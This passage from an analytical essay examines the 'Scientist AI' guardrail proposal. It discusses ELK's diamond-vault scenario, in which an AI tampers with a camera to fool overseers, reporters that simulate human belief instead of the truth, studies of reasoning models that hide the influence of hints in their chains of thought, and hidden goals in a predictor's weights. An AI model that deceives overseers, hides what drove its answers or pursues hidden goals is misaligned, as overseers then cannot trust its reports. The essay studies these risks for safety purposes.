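Training can correct a GFlowNet only on the explanations it samples. Suppose that, in the wet lawn example, it never samples the burst pipe. The network can then converge to 77% for rain and 23% for the sprinkler, with Z at 0.35. Its loss on every sampled explanation will be zero, so the omission won't show up in the loss. This does little harm here, but it would matter a great deal if the missing explanation were the best one.

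Bengio and colleagues compare the problem to finding all the world's mountains with poor eyesight and an altimeter. They hope the network will learn to guess where unexplored peaks lie. They also propose giving it every theory that human scientists have put forward, so that it doesn't overlook known ones. But a guardrail for very capable AI agents may face dangers that no human has described. Murphy's experiments include a milder failure, in which the system had done 15 experiments on an enzyme reaction and chosen a law that levels off at high concentrations, although the true law keeps rising. Its error was more than twice the limit for passing, while a simpler competing method passed.

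A small sample can miss even a known explanation. Suppose a theory with a posterior of 2% implies that a software patch will certainly shut down a hospital network. A guardrail with a 1% limit should block the patch, but a sample of 50 theories would miss the dangerous one 36% of the time. With 300 samples this falls to 0.2%. To handle approximation error in general, the 2026 paper proposes leaving wide safety margins and withholding answers when uncertainty is large. This works only if the system can tell that it is uncertain, and it would have little reason to doubt its answer if all 50 sampled theories implied that the patch was harmless. Designers could deliberately sample harmful explanations more often and correct for the oversampling when averaging, which is a standard technique in statistics.

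The score may be hard to compute. A theory mentions only some aspects of the world, so calculating how well it predicts the data requires summing over everything it leaves out, which is the original problem again. The 2025 paper suggests letting the inference machine estimate these likelihoods. But the inference machine learns partly from cases that the world model generates, so an error in one could reinforce an error in the other. Murphy's system used most of its computing time to fit and score equations, and only a small part to propose them. Better language models would therefore not eliminate most of the computation. The Explainer should reduce it by working on one question at a time.

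The scores also depend on the language used to measure a theory's length, which the proposal does not specify. Suppose one theory is ten bits shorter than its rival in one language and ten bits longer in another. Switching languages changes the prior odds from 1,024 to 1 in its favor to 1,024 to 1 against, a factor of about a million. Plenty of data can overcome this difference, but data are scarcest for rare disasters, where a guardrail matters most. Murphy gave all candidate equations equal priors by default and, on some problems, added a penalty for each extra parameter, tuning its size on validation data. Developers of Scientist AI could tune a prior this way for common events, but they could hardly do so for catastrophes that have never happened.

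## Whether a stated explanation can be trusted

Suppose the search for explanations works, and a guardrail outputs a low risk estimate for a software patch with the explanation "the patch changes only a log file". An operator who relies on this explanation assumes that the network uses the sentence in its ordinary sense and that the risk estimate depended on it. Either assumption can fail without the other. The network might treat the sentence as true whenever an inspector would believe it, even if it is false. Or it might use the ordinary sense but base the estimate on something else.

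### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imagined AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each sequence of actions, then carries out the sequence whose footage looks best to people. Some sequences might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. A network that predicts such footage correctly presumably represents the tampering somewhere, so we would like to ask it whether the diamond is still there. The problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is how to get the network to report what it represents as true.

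Developers could add a component called a reporter that reads the network's internal state and answers questions, and train it on simple cases where people know the right answer. But Christiano and colleagues point out that two different reporters would get perfect scores in this training. A direct translator finds the diamond in the network's own representation of the vault and reports the result. A human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the footage and reports that instead. The two disagree only when the tampering is good enough to fool people, which is when the answer matters most. If the people labeling the training cases ever make a mistake, the human simulator scores better than the direct translator because it reproduces the mistake.

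Favoring the simpler reporter might help, but only while the network's concepts are close enough to ours. A translator needs only a dictionary between the two sets of concepts, which can be simpler than the model of human reasoning that a simulator needs. But the dictionary gets longer as the network's concepts get further from ours, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size, so at some point the simulator becomes the simpler reporter. If the network represented the vault as atoms or physical fields, for example, even "there are two people in the room" would need a complicated translation.

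Another remedy is to penalize inconsistency, since a simulator might report tampering in one scene and deny it in a nearly identical scene where the tampering is slightly better hidden. Christiano and colleagues reply that a bad reporter could learn to pass whatever consistency checks people apply, although they consider this argument far from conclusive. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* raises a similar objection to rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the network's internal state. A bad reporter could use that state as a source of randomness for choosing among stories that people would find plausible.

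Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can describe one plausible case in which it fails. Their counterexamples therefore show that failure is possible, but not that it is likely.

### Semantic anchoring

Unlike the vault, Scientist AI names its latent variables with sentences from the start, so nobody has to attach a reporter to nameless concepts afterwards. Bengio and colleagues argue in the 2026 paper that the data would then fix what each sentence means, which they call semantic anchoring. For example, the words "compound C is toxic" also appear in records of what toxicologists have claimed. The Predictor also has to relate the sentence to its paraphrases and translations, to the statements it implies or contradicts, and to measurements such as the results of animal tests. Giving the sentence one ordinary meaning is the shortest way to account for all of this. An unusual meaning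 would take extra bits to describe and would have to predict the data better to make up for them.

This argument works well against crude misreadings. Suppose the network interpreted "compound C is toxic" as "people believe that compound C is toxic". In the late 1950s, doctors prescribed thalidomide to pregnant women, believing it was safe, and thousands of babies were born with malformed limbs as a result. A theory that equates toxicity with believed toxicity cannot explain the records of those births.

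The reading "people would believe that C is toxic if they investigated as well as they could" is harder to rule out. It gives the right answer for thalidomide and every other case in which investigators eventually found the truth. It differs from the ordinary reading only where nobody could find out, as with perfect tampering, so the data can hardly separate the two, and the choice depends mostly on which is shorter. In English the ordinary reading is shorter because it lacks the clause about investigators. Christiano and colleagues' counterexample suggests that the other reading could be shorter in a system whose internal concepts are very different from ours.

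Scientist AI would also have to learn a great deal about human beliefs, because most of its data are records of what people said. The human simulator's main disadvantage is that it needs a model of human reasoning, which Scientist AI would already have. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* makes the related objection that such a system would be hard to train without human data, but that training on human data brings back the risk of an AI that can play a malicious character. Recording text as communication acts is meant to prevent this kind of imitation, but the network could still use its model of human beliefs to interpret a sentence about the world.

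The Predictor is supposed to spread probability over plausible readings, which offers some protection. Suppose the ordinary and deviant readings fit the data equally well, and each extra bit of length halves a reading's weight. An agent proposes a plan that has a 90% chance of causing undetectable harm on the ordinary reading and no chance on the deviant one. If the ordinary reading is six bits longer, its weight is 1/65 and the estimated risk is 1.4%, so a guardrail with a 1% limit would still block the plan. If it is seven bits longer, which is about the space needed to store one letter of text, the estimate falls to 0.7% and the guardrail allows the plan.

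Bengio and colleagues also argue that isolated misreadings are not very dangerous, because a harmful plan would need many errors that all point the same way. They accept that a systematic misreading that favors harm would be dangerous, but they expect it to be rare. But reading "X is true" as "people would believe X" does produce errors that all point the same way, because it makes the Predictor miss harm wherever people can be fooled, even though nothing in the system is trying to deceive anyone.

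### Proposed tests of meaning

The 2026 paper lists it as an assumption, and not a result, that the Predictor will understand statements as intended. Bengio and colleagues want developers of any actual system to test this, as well as their assumption that facts usually explain text better than habits of speech do. Besides paraphrase and translation tests, they suggest several checks:

- Inspect the Explainer's samples to see whether it explains records by facts about the world or only by other things people said.
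- Ask about the same claim in factual syntax and as a communication act, in different contexts, and check that the answers are consistent.
- Compare pairs of questions that differ in one respect, such as whether the wording states a fact or reports a claim.
- Check that the Predictor respects contradictions and implications between statements.
- Use factual syntax for kinds of statements that appeared in training mostly as claims.

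These tests should expose a network that confuses facts with hearsay. They are much less likely to expose one that confuses the truth with what careful investigators would believe, because the testers are investigators too and can only grade answers they can check. A simulated world might make a better test. Its designers could fool every observer in it, train the Predictor only on those observers' records, and then ask it what really happened. The records would need to contain enough indirect evidence to infer the deception, or even a perfect Predictor would fail.

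### Whether the explanation produced the answer

Even if every statement in an explanation has its ordinary meaning, the explanation may not be the reason for the answer. When the Predictor answers immediately, it does not use a stated explanation, and any reasons the system gives later come from a separate calculation. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues expect that these quick answers will often be more precise than the explanations.

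Users could still ask for more detailed reasons, but each reply would come from the same opaque network, so questioning replaces one large unexplained judgment with several smaller ones. This is useful if a person can check the smaller ones. For example, the operator can open the patch and see which files it changes.

The connection is closer when the system uses the Explainer, because the truth values it draws for the latent statements feed into the final estimate. Suppose the Predictor gives a 95% probability that the patch changes only a log file. It puts the risk of an outage at 0.1% if so and 20% if not. The overall risk is then

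0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.2 ≈ 0.011,

or 1.1%. If the Predictor's direct estimate were 0.1%, it would contradict its own explanation. Bengio and colleagues argue that training would penalize this, so a rationale that sounds plausible but doesn't support its conclusion would increase the loss.

That rules out incoherent rationales, but not false ones that are coherent. If the Predictor wrongly raised the probability of the log-file statement to 99.9%, the same calculation would give a risk of 0.12%, and a direct estimate of 0.12% would agree with the explanation. Only evidence about the patch itself could show that the 99.9% was wrong. The training objective is supposed to penalize every departure from the posterior, including this one, but the penalty is only as good as the system's approximation of the posterior.

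### Information that the names leave out

Concept bottleneck models are an earlier attempt to make a network reason through named concepts. A model that identifies birds might first estimate concepts such as "black wings" and "curved beak", then name the species from those estimates alone. Researchers found that the estimates can carry information unrelated to their names, a problem called leakage. For example, the model might give "black wings" a score of 0.83 for crows and 0.87 for ravens. The final stage could learn to tell the species apart by the second decimal, while a person reading the explanation would see only that the wings are probably black.

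The Explainer's design closes this channel because the system draws "true" or "false" for each latent statement, so each statement passes on one bit, with no decimals that could carry extra information. But the choice of statements can still carry information. An Explainer that picks one of 1,024 equally suitable statements could convey ten bits through the choice alone.

A bigger difference is that Scientist AI has no bottleneck. By the rules of probability, the final estimate must be conditioned on the original question as well as the latent statements. The Predictor could therefore draw "true" for the statement about the log file and then base its estimate on another feature of the patch. Developers could test this by switching the drawn value to "false" and measuring how far the estimate moves. If it hardly moves, the statement contributed little to the answer, even if it looks sensible.

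### What reasoning models show

Nobody can yet run such a test on Scientist AI. The closest evidence comes from reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out a chain of thought before answering. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 of them, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, on 498 multiple-choice questions. Young added hints to the questions, such as an answer suggested by the user or hidden in metadata, and kept the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. A chain of thought counted as faithful if it acknowledged the hint.

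The share of hints that models acknowledged in their chains of thought ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Young reports that Chen and colleagues had earlier found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. The rate also varied with the kind of hint, and across all 12 models the chains acknowledged 53.9% of hints that appealed to the user's opinion. The figures depend on how researchers define an acknowledgment. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

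Users who see only the final answer learn even less. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that 87.5% of chains of thought contained words acknowledging the hint, compared with 28.6% of final answers. Scientist AI could lose information in a similar way. It would average over many runs that may use different latent statements, and a short summary would have to omit most of those statements.

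Explanations also fail in cases that don't involve hints. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes models that made an error in their written steps and still reached the right answer, without mentioning any correction. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), some chains of thought contained no false reason but still gave no basis for predicting what the model did. That paper also cites work in which models answered "yes" to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?"

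The Scientist AI objective should discourage some of these failures. Training would penalize a Predictor for giving high probabilities to two contradictory answers, or to a faulty step and a conclusion that contradicts it, because no consistent set of beliefs allows either. Ordinary language models get no comparable penalty, but *Position* (2026) proposes training them to be self-consistent by changing the factors described as decisive in their chains of thought and rewarding them if their behavior changes accordingly. Young's results also give some reason to think that a different training method could help, because training method and model family predicted faithfulness better than model size did.

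Consistency would help less with explanations that leave out the influence of a hint. Suppose a question mentions that a professor thinks the answer is C. Scientist AI would treat this remark as a communication act and could reasonably count it as evidence. The Explainer would have to include "the answer is C" among its latent statements, but it would not have to mention that the professor's remark made C probable. A user could check whether the remark had this effect by asking the question again without it. This would be a better test for Scientist AI than for a language model, because each version of the question has a correct probability, and the difference between the two probabilities is how much the remark should count.

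*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent relation between whether an answer was correct and how faithful it was to the stated reasoning. Developers therefore could not show that Scientist AI's explanations are faithful by showing that its answers are right. Less faithful answers did tend to be more uncertain, with rank correlations between 0.33 and 0.80. Withholding uncertain answers, as Scientist AI is supposed to do, might therefore remove some answers that are unfaithful to the stated reasoning.

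How much the text matters also seems to vary. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserted errors into chains of thought and found that their effect on what the model wrote next depended on the difficulty of the task. If Scientist AI behaves similarly, tests on easy questions would be weak evidence about its explanations of hard ones.

### Hidden agendas

A theory might explain the data well and also contain instructions that serve a hidden goal. Paul Christiano raised this possibility in 2016, and Bengio and colleagues give two reasons in their 2025 paper to think it unlikely. The instructions would make the theory longer, which lowers its prior. Working out how to serve that goal would also use computing power that the network needs for prediction, so the theory would seem to fit the data less well. They add that this threat needs more research.

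The argument from length works better against a goal that someone has added to an otherwise honest theory than against a theory whose short rules give rise to an agent, much as the laws of physics gave rise to people. This is because the prior penalizes the length of the rules but not the complexity of what develops from them. The argument from computing power still applies, and probably more strongly, because simulating such a world would take a great deal of computation. That protection would weaken as computers improve.

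The 2026 paper adds that a theory can describe a malicious agent without turning the Predictor into one. If such a theory dominated the posterior, questions about the data would reveal it. The Predictor would also predict that the agent would cause harm, which would make the guardrail more cautious. This reassurance depends on semantic anchoring, because it holds only if the theory describes the agent in words that have their ordinary meaning.

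A goal could also arise in the Predictor's weights, outside any theory. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their design only partly solves the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), because the network may have internal beliefs that no statement can express. A process in the weights could then produce coherent explanations while distorting the estimates that matter for safety. They argue that serious harm would require coordinated errors across many questions. Their main theorem bounds the probability of a dangerous Predictor by the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of training loss, multiplied by the largest factor by which training could increase that share. They argue that both quantities are small but do not prove it.

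A commenter on the forum post where Bengio and colleagues announced the 2025 paper objected that several world models might fit the data equally well, each with its own consistent set of answers. A superintelligent system could choose among them, and people might not be able to tell. An exact posterior would rule out this choice because it averages over all the models, but an approximation that has missed some of them could still allow it.

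Another commenter defended the general approach, arguing that training a system on its outputs alone is much less likely to produce a dangerous agent than rewarding it for long-term results in the world. The commenter accepted that an agent could still appear by accident, because nobody understands training well enough to rule it out.
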